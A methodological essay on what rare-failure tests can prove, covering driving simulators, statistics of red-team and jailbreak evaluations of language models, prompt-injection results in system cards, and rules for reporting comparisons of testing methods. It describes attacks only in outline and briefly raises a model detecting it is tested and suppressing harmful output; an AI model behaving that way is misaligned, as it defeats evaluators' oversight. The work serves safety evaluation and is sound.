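A team can estimate an overall failure rate from scenario-based tests by multiplying the failure rate for each scenario type by that type's share of real driving, then adding the products. In the SimFusion experiment, 40% of the cut-in tests in the detailed simulator failed, but the search targeted dangerous cases, so typical cut-ins would fail far less often. If, for example, cut-ins within the tested ranges made up one in 1,000 real scenarios and 2% of randomly drawn ones failed, they would contribute two failures per 100,000 scenarios. The experiment measured neither how common these cut-ins are nor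 how often randomly drawn ones fail, so its 772 failures can't show how dangerous the car is.

### Comparing a simulator with the road

Even a correctly weighted result can be wrong if the simulator is inaccurate. Zhao and colleagues propose checking the simulator by comparing failure rates in simulation and on the road. It passes if the two estimates differ by less than a chosen tolerance with, for example, 95% probability.

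In the worked example, a car has 17 near misses in 500 road scenarios (3.4%) and 45 in 2,000 simulated ones (2.25%). The difference is 1.15 percentage points, with a standard error of 0.88, and the tolerance is two points. A normal approximation gives an 83% probability that the difference is within the tolerance, so the simulator fails the check. After an improvement raises the simulated near misses to 58 in 2,000, the probability is just over 95% and the simulator passes.

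The formula breaks down when neither the road nor the simulator produces any failures. Both estimates and the estimated standard error would then be zero, so the calculation would give a probability of 100% and the simulator would pass. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that the normal approximation fails for rare events, and they warn that a simulator can pass when it misses the same failures as a small road sample. An exact two-sided interval for no failures in 500 road scenarios still allows a true rate of up to 0.74%, 74 times the one in 10,000 used in the example above.

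Using near misses avoids some of this problem because they are common enough to compare. But a simulator could reproduce near misses well without reproducing the failures that matter most, such as a sensor not detecting a pedestrian.

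## Red-team tests of language models that find no harmful output

Red teaming means deliberately attacking a system to find out how it fails. With a language model, people or other models write prompts designed to draw out harmful answers, such as instructions for making a weapon. Some teams send a fixed set of prompts, and one widely used set, AdvBench, contains 520. Others run an adaptive campaign, in which each prompt depends on the model's earlier answers. The oracle, usually called a *judge*, is a person or, more often, another model that decides whether an answer is harmful. Teams report the *attack success rate*, the share of harmful requests that got a harmful answer, and developers hope to report zero.

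### What 520 clean answers are worth

If 520 independent prompts produce no harmful answers, the rule of three puts an upper bound of about 0.57% on the rate of harmful answers. A regulator may also want to know how much such a result should change their view of the model. Kaur (2026), *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, a preprint from the company laboratory APIsec Research Labs, measures this with a *likelihood ratio*, the probability of the result if the model is risky divided by its probability if the model is acceptable.

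Suppose a risky model answers one prompt in 1,000 harmfully and an acceptable one answers one in 2,000 harmfully. The risky model has a 59.4% chance of answering 520 prompts without a harmful answer (0.999^520), and the acceptable one has a 77.1% chance. The likelihood ratio is 59.4/77.1, or 0.77. Someone who thought a model was equally likely to be risky or acceptable should, after seeing no harmful answers to 520 prompts, lower the probability that it is risky from 50% to 44%.

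If the two rates being compared are instead 1% and 0.5%, the likelihood ratio is 0.07, and the probability that the higher rate is the true one falls from 50% to 7%. The same 520 answers are good evidence about common harms but very weak evidence about rare ones.

*Explanatory Engagement Under Rare Anomalous Failure* (Mao, 2026) describes an experiment with known failure rates that had too few trials to reliably detect the rarest failures. Three small language models used a software tool repeatedly, and Mao made the tool fail at random to see how the models would explain it. These failures were tool errors rather than harmful answers, but the chance of observing none is calculated the same way. The three lowest failure rates ranged from one in 1,000 to one in 10,000, and each combination of model and settings got 50 trials. None of the 90 combinations at those rates recorded a failure. Even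 at one in 1,000, 50 trials have a 95% chance of containing no failures.

Mao had predicted that models would stop engaging with failures once failures became rare enough, and the empty results at first seemed to support this. But when Mao forced one failure in each combination, the explanations from models that had to explain it immediately levelled off at 17 to 19 words instead of collapsing.

The 90 empty combinations are also weaker evidence than 90 independent results would be. Mao used one random seed for all 30 combinations at each rate, so those 30 probably shared the same sequence of draws. If so, there were only three independent sequences, and the chance that all three would be empty was 92%.

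### When a clean result outweighs a failure

One harmful answer in 520 has a likelihood ratio of 1.54 for the rates of one in 1,000 and one in 2,000. On a logarithmic scale, that is 1.7 times as much evidence as a clean result provides. Kaur shows that the order reverses when the risky rate is above

p = ln(1/r) / [2n(1 − r)]

where n is the number of prompts and r is the acceptable rate divided by the risky one. For 520 prompts and a ratio of one half, the crossing point is 0.13%, or about one in 750. At a risky rate of 1%, a clean result carries 1.4 times as much evidence as a single harmful answer.

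When the risky rate is 1%, a clean result and a single harmful answer are both evidence that the model is acceptable, though the clean result is stronger evidence. A risky model would give 5.2 harmful answers on average and an acceptable one 2.6, so an acceptable model is more likely to give just one. Kaur notes that a single harmful answer becomes evidence of risk only when the risky rate is below about 0.27%, which is twice the crossing rate. A clean result therefore outweighs a harmful answer that points the other way only when the risky rate is between 0.13% and 0.27%.

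Kaur separately considers whether a model can produce a particular harmful answer at all. One reproduced example is very strong evidence that it can, but a test that finds none provides almost no evidence about an ability that appears only rarely.

### How many prompts a claim needs

The same formulas give the number of clean answers needed to support a claim. Each column shows a rate at which a risky model would answer harmfully, and the acceptable rate is half that rate.

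| Claim after no harmful answers | 1 in 100 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The odds that the model is risky halve | 138 | 1,386 | 13,862 | 138,629 |
| A risky model had less than a 5% chance of this result | 299 | 2,995 | 29,956 | 299,572 |
| The odds fall tenfold | 458 | 4,602 | 46,049 | 460,514 |
| The odds fall a hundredfold | 915 | 9,204 | 92,097 | 921,028 |

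AdvBench has enough prompts to support the first three claims when the rate of harm is one in 100, but none of them when it is one in 1,000. Kaur treats 100,000 prompts as a practical limit, which is too few to show even a halving of the odds when the rate is one in 100,000. For harms that rare, Kaur recommends relying on other kinds of evidence, but does not claim that any particular harm is that rare.

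How much evidence a regulator needs depends on the stakes. If releasing a risky model would do 100 times as much harm as needlessly delaying an acceptable one, and the model is equally likely to be either before testing, the test results must lower the odds that it is risky by a factor of 100 to justify release.

Showing that a new model is safer than an old one takes many more prompts. Kaur simulated a drop in the violation rate from 1% to 0.5%, using a one-sided test at the 0.05 level. AdvBench had 22.6% power to detect the drop, and HarmBench, with 400 prompts, had 18.7%. Reaching 80% power takes about 3,700 prompts per model, or 4,670 with a two-sided test. The two-sided figure agrees with the earlier rule that detecting a doubling or halving takes about 71 violations. Across both models, 4,670 prompts each would produce about 70 violations, while AdvBench would produce about eight.

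None of the eight test sets in Kaur's audit reached 80% power. SafetyBench, with 2,100 questions, had the highest power at 59.3%, but it is a multiple-choice test and isn't designed to elicit harmful answers.

These figures assume that the two models' results are independent samples, but testers usually give both models the same prompts. In the best case, where the new model fails only on prompts that the old one also fails on, McNemar's paired test would need about 1,600 prompts for 80% power.

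### Assumed rates, similar prompts and two hypotheses

Developers publish few harm rates, so Kaur had to assume them. The rates in the table describe a hypothetical risky model, not the one being tested. Kaur blurs this distinction by describing AdvBench as being run on a category with a "one percent base rate". A model with a true harm rate of 1% would have only a 0.5% chance of completing AdvBench without a harmful answer. The tester has to decide which rate would be unacceptable, and the table then shows how many harmless answers, with no harmful ones, are needed as evidence that the model's rate is lower.

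The calculations also assume that prompts are independent, although many are rewordings of a few templates. If AdvBench's 520 prompts came in groups of 25 with a correlation of 0.1 within each group, the design effect would reduce the effective sample size to about 150, and the likelihood ratio would rise from 0.77 to roughly 0.93.

Kaur's choice of an acceptable rate has a limited effect on the results. Comparing a failure rate of one in 1,000 with a perfectly safe model, instead of one that fails half as often, lowers the ratio from 0.77 to 0.59 and would roughly halve the numbers of prompts in the three rows about odds.

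Allowing only two possible rates is a bigger simplification. Someone who thought the model might fail on 5% of prompts would learn a great deal from 520 clean answers, which would practically rule out that rate. The cost calculation also fits poorly with rates this close together, because it assigns no cost to releasing the acceptable model, which would still give half as many harmful answers as the risky one.

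The prompts in a red-team test may not resemble what the model will receive in use. Kaur compared AdvBench and HarmBench with 9,089 real user queries and found that the benchmark prompts were more than three times as similar to one another as to the queries. The queries came mostly from ordinary users, so the comparison can't show how closely the benchmarks resemble real attacks.

### What a failed campaign shows

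Like a run of a search method, an adaptive campaign counts as one trial, however many prompts it contains. For campaigns, Kaur replaces the harm rates with the campaign's chance of success against a risky model, q₁, and against an acceptable one, q₀. After n independent campaigns that all fail, the likelihood ratio is

[(1 − q₁) / (1 − q₀)]^n

| Success against a risky model | Success against an acceptable model | Failed campaigns | Likelihood ratio |
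|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10% | 1 | 0.11 |
| 90% | 85% | 5 | 0.13 |
| 90% | 90% | any number | 1 |

These rates are illustrative, not measured. One failed campaign like that in the top row provides about as much evidence as 4,400 clean prompts on whether the harm rate is one in 1,000 or one in 2,000. The campaign in the bottom row succeeds equally often against both kinds of model, so its failure is no evidence of safety. Success rates can be equal when the judge flags harmless answers or when a skilled attacker can eventually get something harmful from almost any model. A high attack success rate therefore doesn't make a campaign a good test.

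Measuring q₁ requires a positive control, which here is a model known to be unsafe. Kaur says laboratories routinely build such models but almost never report how often their red-team campaigns succeed against them. Measuring q₀ is harder because it requires a model known to be acceptable.

A few control campaigns can't estimate q₁ and q₀ precisely. If a campaign succeeds in nine of ten attempts against the unsafe model and one of ten against the acceptable one, the 95% intervals run from 55% to 99.7% for q₁ and from 0.3% to 45% for q₀. With q₁ at the bottom of its interval and q₀ at the top, one failed campaign has a likelihood ratio of 0.80, compared with 0.11 at the observed rates. The control may also overstate the campaign's effectiveness if the model under test detects that it is being tested and suppresses harmful output.

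### When two attack success rates are comparable

In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) argue that many published comparisons of attack success rates would be invalid even with unlimited data. For a comparison to be valid, the rates have to estimate comparable quantities and be measured accurately.

The main example is a published comparison of attacks on the model Llama 2 13B. An attack called Generation Exploitation scored 89%, and an older one called GCG scored 31%. GCG got one answer to each harmful request, while Generation Exploitation got 392 under 49 different settings, and a scoring model picked the most promising one for the judge. If each answer has only a 1% chance of being harmful, 392 answers have a 98% chance of including at least one harmful answer.

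Chouldechova and colleagues then measured how much repetition mattered. They gave two Llama 2 models 100 harmful requests. The success rate for single answers stayed around 20% under most settings, but the share of requests with at least one success in 49 answers rose as the settings made the answers more random. In another experiment, they asked Llama 2 7B each of 160 unmodified requests 50 times, and 83% succeeded at least once. The best of 17 *jailbreaks*, techniques for getting around a model's refusals, had scored 88% in an earlier study with a different judge. A new jailbreak that gets many attempts should therefore have to succeed more often than repeating the unmodified request.

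A result of zero can be ambiguous in the same way. If every answer had the same independent chance of being harmful, finding no harmful answers would give an upper bound on that chance of 3% with one answer to each of 100 requests, and 0.008% with 392 answers to each.

Judges make mistakes too, and these can create differences between equally safe models. If a judge correctly flags a share t of harmful answers and wrongly flags a share f of harmless ones, the expected attack success rate is

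t × α + f × (1 − α)

where α is the true rate. In one example by Chouldechova and colleagues, two models both have a true rate of 50%, and the judge is 80% accurate on each. It makes different kinds of mistakes on the two models, however, so their measured rates are 46% and 60%.

When a test finds no harmful answers, any that the judge missed matter most. If the judge detects only 70% of harmful answers, the upper bound on the rate of harmful answers, after 520 answers judged harmless, rises from 0.57% to 0.82%.

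The prompts may not be harmful. Chouldechova and colleagues reviewed ten prompts that a well-known study had labelled as breaking OpenAI's rules on political activities and found only one clear violation. Another category included a request for tips on using adult dating apps. If the judge correctly accepts the answers to such prompts, those prompts increase the test's sample size without testing whether the model will produce harmful output.

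### Asking the same question 10,000 times

A model that refuses a request once may answer it on another attempt, because language models normally choose their words partly at random. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) put 313 harmful requests to five models, without jailbreaks, in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*. They first took one answer per request with the randomness switched off, then sampled 10,000 answers per request.

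| Model | Requests with a harmful single answer | Requests with at least one harmful answer in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

A single answer per request hardly distinguishes the last four models, whose percentages correspond to five, five, three and one requests. Even the largest difference, five requests against one, gives a p-value of about 0.2. The differences between the models are much larger when each request is sampled repeatedly.

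However, it also gives the judge more chances to make a mistake. A judge that wrongly flags one harmless answer in 10,000 would flag 63% of requests at least once, even if the model never answered harmfully. The low figure for Olmo-3-7B shows that the judge wrongly flagged fewer than one in 10,000 of its answers, but false alarms may have been more common for other models.

Sampling 10,000 answers per request takes a lot of compute, so Angell and colleagues use *importance sampling*. They make harmful answers more common by adding a vector to the model's internal activations, which creates an unsafe version of it. They weight each harmful answer by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the unsafe version. The sum of these weights divided by the total number of sampled answers estimates the original model's rate of harmful answers. The estimates matched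 those from ordinary sampling but needed only a tenth to a twentieth as many answers, and 500 answers were enough to estimate rates of around one in 10,000.

This method avoids Kaur's limit of 100,000 prompts, which applies to ordinary independent trials. It requires access to the model's internals, so outside testers usually can't use it on commercial models. If the unsafe version rarely produces some kind of harm that the original can produce, an estimate from a few hundred answers will probably be too low. Angell and colleagues also found that even innocent rewording of a request could change its rate by several orders of magnitude, so the rate for one request is a poor guide to others.

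### Forecasting from a small test

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) tried to predict failures among many prompts from a much smaller test. Their method works like the closeness measures in driving tests. Instead of recording only whether a prompt succeeded, it uses the prompt's probability p of getting a harmful answer:

1. Estimate p for every prompt in the test.
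2. Convert each p to a score, −ln(−ln p), which rises as p rises.
3. Take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line relating each score to the logarithm of the share of prompts that score higher.
4. Extend the line to estimate the highest score among, say, 90,000 prompts, and convert it back to a probability.

The straight line comes from extreme value theory, which describes how the largest values in a sample behave. The team tested the method on requests for help with dangerous chemicals and biological agents. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the risk at 90,000 prompts, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true risk. Across all test sizes, forecasts of the highest probability were within a factor of ten 72% of the time and too low 34% of the time. Forecasts from a simpler method based on a bell curve were too low 72% of the time.

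The forecasts come without a margin of error, and they depend on only ten prompts, so another sample could give a quite different line. Jones and colleagues tested them on sets of prompts up to 1,000 times larger than the original, but always drawn from the same source. These tests therefore don't show how well the forecasts hold for real attackers, who change their prompts when old ones stop working.

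An outside tester who has seen no harmful answers also can't use the method without the model's output probabilities, because they have no data to fit the line to. In most of the experiments, the team calculated the probability of a specific harmful text directly from the model, which is possible even if that text never appears. When they relied on sampled answers instead, they took 100 per prompt, or 500 when fewer than ten prompts had produced anything harmful.

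### Zeros in system cards

In a prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in material that a model reads, such as a web page. According to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*, Anthropic's *system card* for Claude Opus 5, a document that includes the developer's safety results, reports a 0% attack success rate for browser agents in 129 scenarios. If the scenarios are independent, the upper bound on the success rate is 2.3%. In another prompt-injection test, attackers who had 15 attempts succeeded 2.0% of the time.

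The success rate of attacks on Anthropic's earlier Claude Opus 4.6 depended heavily on the setting. VentureBeat reports a 0% success rate across 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment. In a system with a graphical interface and no added safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and the rate reached 78.6% by the 200th attempt. If every attempt had an independent 17.8% chance of success, 25 attempts would have been enough to reach 99%. Some attacks must therefore be much less likely to work than others, even when repeated, so readers need to know the number of distinct scenarios as well as the number of attempts.

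Some reports give a rate without the number of tests behind it. OpenAI says that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of the requests in its cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but doesn't give the number of requests beside those figures. About 30 independent requests per model would probably be enough to detect a difference that large. The number matters more for judging how precisely OpenAI measured the 8.5% of requests that GPT-6 Astra didn't refuse.

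OpenAI's system card for Astra describes retesting the model with jailbreaks from earlier testing periods, along with new automated attacks. Finding no harmful output with the old jailbreaks would help check whether repairs had worked, but it would provide little evidence about undiscovered attacks.

Kaur reviewed nine developer documents and found only one harm measure with an exact numerator and denominator. Even exact counts can be hard to interpret. The Claude 2 model card, which Kaur also discusses, reports harmful answers to four of 328 prompts, giving a 95% interval of 0.33% to 3.09%. But Anthropic sampled five answers per prompt and counted prompts rather than answers, so readers can't work out the share of answers that were harmful.

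Margins of error can also include impossible negative rates when the measured rate is near zero. In the 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4.1, Anthropic reports that an earlier model, Claude Opus 4, wrongly refused 0.01% of harmless prompts in one mode, with a margin of ±0.07%. That range extends down to −0.06%.

Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) explain in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* that the usual margin for an observed rate p̂, 1.96 × √[p̂(1 − p̂)/n], works poorly with small counts because it relies on the central limit theorem. If p̂ is zero, the margin is zero too, as if the test had proved that the model never fails. In their simulations with 100 questions, nominal 95% intervals contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time.

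They recommend the *Wilson interval*, which stays between 0% and 100%, or a Bayesian interval with a uniform prior. After no harmful answers to 520 prompts, the Wilson interval runs from 0% to 0.73% and the Bayesian one from 0.005% to 0.71%. The Bayesian interval excludes zero because it leaves out 2.5% of the probability at each end. A one-sided upper bound keeps zero in the range.

Bowyer and colleagues based their main simulations on true rates spread evenly between 0% and 100%, which is reasonable for exam questions but not for rare harms. If the true rate is one in 3,000, a 95% Wilson interval from 520 prompts contains it only about 84% of the time, because a single harmful answer puts the lower limit above the true rate. Whatever the true rate is, the Clopper-Pearson interval, which they consider too wide, contains it at least 95% of the time if the trials are independent.

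## When to omit or qualify a comparison, and how to report it

A team with three successful runs for one method and none for the other has to decide whether to publish a p-value, publish only the counts, or leave the comparison out. If it decides after seeing the result, it can easily keep only the comparisons that favour its own method. Setting the procedure before running the tests makes this harder.

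### Five questions to ask in order

1. Did both methods test the same system, with the same oracle and the same budget? If not, and the team can't correct for the difference, it can make no claim about the methods.
2. How many independent runs did each method have? One run each supports no claim about the methods. Two or three each support only counts and bounds, because Fisher's exact test can't reach significance with so few.
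3. Could any split of the successful runs have been significant? If there were too few successes, the team should report counts and bounds without a test.
4. Did each method find a known fault in a positive control? If one failed, the team can make no claim until it knows why. If there was no control, the comparison needs a stated limit, or no claim at all when neither method found anything.
5. Did the team plan the comparison before seeing the results? If not, the comparison needs a stated limit.

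The least favourable answer decides how much the team can claim.

| Outcome | When it applies | What to print |
|---|---|---|
| Full comparison | All five answers are favourable | Counts, p-value and an interval for the difference |
| Comparison with a stated limit | A test could be significant, but there was no control, no plan or little power | The same, with the limit beside the result |
| Counts and bounds without a test | There were too few runs or successes for any split to be significant | Counts, with intervals for each method and for the difference |
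| No claim about the methods | The conditions differed, each method had one run, a control failed, or neither method found anything and there was no control | Each method's counts, as findings about the software only |

A team can sometimes correct for a difference in oracle or budget after the runs are finished. It can apply one oracle to the stored recordings from both methods, or count only the violations that the longer runs found within the shorter budget. The second correction is unfair to a search designed to use its full budget, for example one that explores widely in the first half.

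An unequal budget matters less when the method with the larger one did worse. Panthi and Abdelfattah compared their warnings with a second language model that reviews each action before the agent takes it. The agents' task completion rate was 11 percentage points higher with the warnings than with the reviewer (p = 0.014), although the reviewer added 498% to the running cost and the warnings only 7%. The comparison still needs to be qualified, because they designed it after seeing related results and rebuilt the reviewer with a different language model from the original's.

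A comparison may have enough successes for a significant result to be possible but still have little power, so a team with a non-significant result should also report the minimum detectable effect.

The team should set a pass mark for the positive control in advance. For ten runs, a reasonable mark is a detection rate of 26%, because a method that finds a fault less often than that has more than a 5% chance of missing it in all ten runs. In 20 control runs, this means finding the known fault at least six times. A stricter team could require the whole 95% interval for the detection rate to lie above 26%, which means finding the fault at least ten times in those 20 runs.

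A failed control may mean that the method is weak or that someone installed it wrongly. If the team can rule out an installation error, the control is itself a useful comparison. For example, nine detections in 20 runs for A against none in 20 for B would give a p-value of 0.001, though the result would apply only to the planted fault.

A comparison can also be partly planned. Panthi and Abdelfattah fixed the tasks and settings for some studies before looking at the outcomes, and labelled the others retrospective. After one run, they found they had placed some faults imprecisely. They discarded the run, amended the protocol, and disclosed that they had already seen the first results. Readers can then decide how much weight to give the repeat run.

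The procedure leads to a different outcome for each of these comparisons from earlier sections:

| Comparison | Main reason | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Searching for cut-in failures in a detailed or a simple simulator (Sorokin and colleagues) | All six runs succeeded in one simulator and none in the other. The simple simulator did produce failures in emergency braking, which serves as a rough control | Full comparison |
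| Specific or general warnings for AI agents (Panthi and Abdelfattah) | The study could easily have missed a difference of less than 18 points | Comparison with a stated limit |
| ROMAN or ABLE as a generator of driving scenarios (Chi and colleagues) | Each method had three runs | Counts and bounds without a test |
| Generation Exploitation or GCG as an attack on Llama 2 (Chouldechova and colleagues) | One attack got 392 answers to each request and the other got one | No claim about the methods |

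### The argument over leaving comparisons out

Researchers disagree about what to do with a comparison that has too little data. Some think an underpowered test does more harm than good because people misread it. Altman and Bland (1995), in *Absence of evidence is not evidence of absence*, describe a trial of two treatments for bleeding from swollen veins. A calculation had shown that the trial needed 1,800 patients, but it included only 100. If the treatments differed by the amount the doctors considered important, the trial had a 5% chance of a significant result, which is no better than the usual chance of a false positive when there is no difference. The investigators concluded that the treatments were equally effective, although the 95% confidence interval allowed the cure rates to differ by up to 20 percentage points.

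The opposing view is that leaving comparisons out hides unfavourable results. Arcuri and Briand give the example of an award-winning 2009 paper on automatic bug repair, which ran an evolutionary search 100 times on each program but never compared it with random search. The search began with 40 random candidates, and in half of the cases it found a repair within an average of at most 41 evaluations. Arcuri and Briand conclude that in those cases the search typically succeeded before any evolution had started, so random search would probably have done about as well.

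Medical researchers have the same problem with side effects. EQUATOR Network's *Harms*, part of the guidance on the CONSORT rules for reporting clinical trials, cites a reanalysis of six trials of the drug gabapentin. The reanalysis found evidence of important harms that the published reports had not disclosed. The guidance strongly discourages using thresholds to choose which harms to report.

Selective omission can make two equally good methods look very different. Suppose A and B each find a violation in 10% of runs, and a team compares them on many systems, with ten runs of each method per system. If the team publishes only the comparisons in which A is ahead and drops the rest as "underpowered", A's average published lead will be about 15 percentage points.

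Dropping small studies also prevents anyone from combining them. Altman and Bland cite an overview of trials of clot-dissolving drugs after heart attacks. Only five of 24 trials had found a significant effect, but the combined results showed a 22% reduction in deaths.

The two views are compatible, because one is an objection to misleading p-values and the other to missing results. A team can leave out the test as long as it always prints the counts, from which any reader can calculate Fisher's p-value in seconds. But it has to write the rule for leaving out the test before it sees the results. For ten runs per method, the rule could be:

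> We will run a significance test for a system only if at least five of the 20 runs find a violation and at least five do not. We will publish the counts for every system and every method.

The rule mentions unsuccessful runs because the test can't reach significance with only four of those either.

This rule depends only on the total number of successes, so it doesn't favour either method. If A and B are equally good, each is equally likely to be ahead on a system with four successes. The rule also doesn't reduce power under Fisher's test, since the tests it removes could never have been significant. Testing only when both methods found something would remove the clearest results, such as ten successes against none.

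The plan also has to set the number of runs. A team that keeps adding runs until the p-value falls below 0.05 will find false differences much more than 5% of the time.

### Writing up three successes against none

In the running example, suppose methods A and B each had ten independent runs on the same driving software, with the same simulator, oracle and budget of 300 tests per run. There were three successes in total, so no split between the methods could have been statistically significant. The team also planted a braking fault in a copy of the software. Method A found it in nine of 20 control runs and method B in eight of 20, so both passed the 26% mark. The team planned the comparison and adopted the rule above before the first run.

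The small number of successes decides the outcome, which is counts and bounds without a test. The result paragraph could read:

> We ran each method ten times on the same driving software, with 300 simulated cut-in scenarios per run. Method A found at least one violation in 3 of 10 runs (95% interval for its success rate: 7% to 65%). Method B found none in 10 runs (0% to 31%). A's observed success rate was 30 percentage points higher (95% interval for the difference: 11 points lower to 65 points higher). We replayed A's violations and confirmed them, so the software has at least one fault that B did not find. We did not perform a significance test because our plan required at least five successful runs for one. A found a planted braking fault in 9 of 20 control runs, and B found it in 8 of 20. These results do not show which method is more likely to find violations in this software or how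 often the software would fail on the road.

The table row would be:

| System and scenario | Budget per run | A: successful runs | B: successful runs | A minus B | Planted fault found | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driving software, cut-ins | 300 tests | 3/10 (7% to 65%) | 0/10 (0% to 31%) | +30 points (−11 to +65) | A 9/20, B 8/20 | Not tested: fewer than 5 successes |

The last cell gives a reason because a dash could mean that the team forgot the test or disliked its result.

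Small changes to the example would change what the team can report. If A had succeeded in five runs, the plan would have required a test, and the team could report the p-value of 0.033 in a full comparison. If A had used 600 tests per run, the team would have to recount A's successes using only the first 300 tests of each run. Without the records to do that, the team could report only that the software has a fault.

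### Five faulty sentences and their corrections

The first three rows use the running example. The fourth covers the hypothetical case in which A also found nothing, and the last uses the earlier example of six runs of 600 tests.

| Faulty | Correct |
|---|---|
| B is ineffective. | B found no violations in ten runs, so its success rate on this software could be as high as 31%. |
| B found 100% fewer violations than A. | A found violations in 3 of 10 runs and B in 0 of 10, a difference of 30 percentage points (95% interval: −11 to +65). |
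| There was no significant difference, so the methods are equivalent. | The experiment was too small to show which method is better. B's success rate could be 65 points lower than A's or 11 points higher. |
| Neither method found a violation, so the software is safe. | Neither method found a violation in ten runs of 300 tests. Both can find a planted braking fault, but these runs do not measure the failure rate on the road. |
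| A found 40 violations in 3,600 tests and B found none (p < 0.001). | A found 40 violations, all in one of its six runs. B found none in six runs. |

The first mistake also appears in published medical research. Altman and Bland (2004), in *Confidence intervals illuminate absence of evidence*, criticise a trial whose researchers concluded that removing the adenoids is not effective against further ear infections. The 95% interval still allowed an absolute reduction in risk of 18%. The researchers were looking for a 25% reduction. If that figure was also absolute, they could fairly have said that they had ruled out a benefit that large, which is a much narrower claim than the one they made.

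The phrase "100% fewer" is true whenever one count is zero and the other isn't. It applies equally to 1 violation against 0 and to 1,000 against 0, so it doesn't indicate how strong the evidence is.

### What existing guidelines ask for

Altman and Bland (1995) object to calling a non-significant trial "negative", because the word implies that the trial showed there was no difference. They cite a review of 71 trials with p-values above 0.1, in which only 30% were large enough to have a 90% chance of detecting even a 50% difference between treatments. They recommend responding to a claim of "no evidence" of an effect by first asking whether there is any information at all. Their advice on interpretation applies directly to testing methods, but it doesn't tell a team which numbers to report.

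The EQUATOR Network's CONSORT guidance is more specific. It recommends reporting the number of participants at risk in each group, the number who withdrew because of harms, the number with at least one harm and, where appropriate, the number of harmful events. A team comparing testing methods could similarly report the number of runs it started, the number that crashed, the number with at least one violation and the total number of violations.

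CONSORT also requires researchers to report zero events for any harm they looked for systematically. In the guidance's example of good reporting, a trial of malaria drugs in pregnancy, the table includes rashes even though two of the three groups had none. For driving tests, the equivalent condition is that the oracle checked for that type of violation. The guidance states that trials can't detect differences in rare harms, but researchers should still report the counts. This is similar to reporting counts and bounds without a statistical test.

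The CONSORT extension for harms, updated in 2022, also asks researchers to explain why they omitted an outcome and say where readers can find the data. This is probably the most useful rule to borrow for comparisons of testing methods, but having a rule doesn't guarantee good reporting. *Assessment of Harms Reporting Quality in Randomized Controlled Trials of Aesthetic Rhinoplasty* found that only 14 of 58 trials of cosmetic nose surgery adequately reported which benefits and harms they planned to measure, and how.

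ACM SIGSOFT, a professional group for software engineering, publishes 19 standards for different kinds of research, with checklists for authors and reviewers. One of them, *The General Standard*, requires papers to disclose all major limitations, support their conclusions with explicit evidence and avoid misleading language. A reviewer could object to "B is ineffective" on any of these grounds. Reviewers can more easily check whether a paper reports the number of successes for each method, as Arcuri and Briand request.

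### Which of Kaur's fields to require

Kaur proposes a 22-field template for red-team tests that find nothing harmful in a language model. A team completes it once for each model and category of harm. Kaur did not design it for comparing methods, so some fields matter much more than others for that purpose.

| Fields | For a comparison of methods | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Harm category, attack procedure, unit counted as one trial, number of trials, number of harmful results, answers per prompt | Require | The team already has them, and readers can't check the comparison without them |
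| Upper confidence bound | Require | It follows from the counts |
| Minimum detectable effect | Require if the plan includes a test | It takes one calculation before testing |
| Correlation between prompts, effective sample size, adjusted bound | Require the number of prompts per template instead | A test with no harmful results can't reveal the correlation |
| Success rate against a model known to be unsafe | Require the counts from a positive control | It shows whether the method can find anything |
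| Success rate against an acceptable model | Ask for an upper bound | A precise estimate is expensive |
| Similarity to real use, consistency across rewordings, success of unfamiliar attacks | Optional | Each needs extra data or experiments |
| Evidence needed for release | Leave to the people deciding on release | It concerns the model's safety, not which method is better |

Laboratories already hold the counts the template needs, but often not the two success rates, although Kaur claims they hold all the data. Estimating a success rate of about 90% against an unsafe model to within ten percentage points takes about 35 campaigns. Estimating a rate of about 10% against an acceptable model to the same precision takes another 35. If each campaign took an expert two days, one method would need 140 working days before the real test began.

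An upper bound takes much less testing. If ten campaigns against an acceptable model all fail, the success rate against it is at most 26% with 95% confidence. Assuming a 90% success rate against the unsafe model, one failed campaign against the model under test would have a likelihood ratio of at most 0.14, close to the 0.11 in the earlier example. Kaur also recommends an upper bound when a team can't estimate the success rate against an acceptable model.

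Kaur's field for similarity to real use would be the hardest to complete. Testers would have to report the distance between the test prompts and each kind of prompt that the model will receive, including real attacks. Kaur knows of no large public collection of real attacks, so most outside testers couldn't fill in this field.

The template also has an "observed power" field. Kaur's version uses a difference chosen in advance, so it isn't circular, but it adds little once a team has stated its minimum detectable effect.

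A template for comparing methods would need four easily reported fields that Kaur's lacks: the budget of each run, the oracle or judge, whether the methods shared the same prompts or starting scenarios, and the date of the plan.
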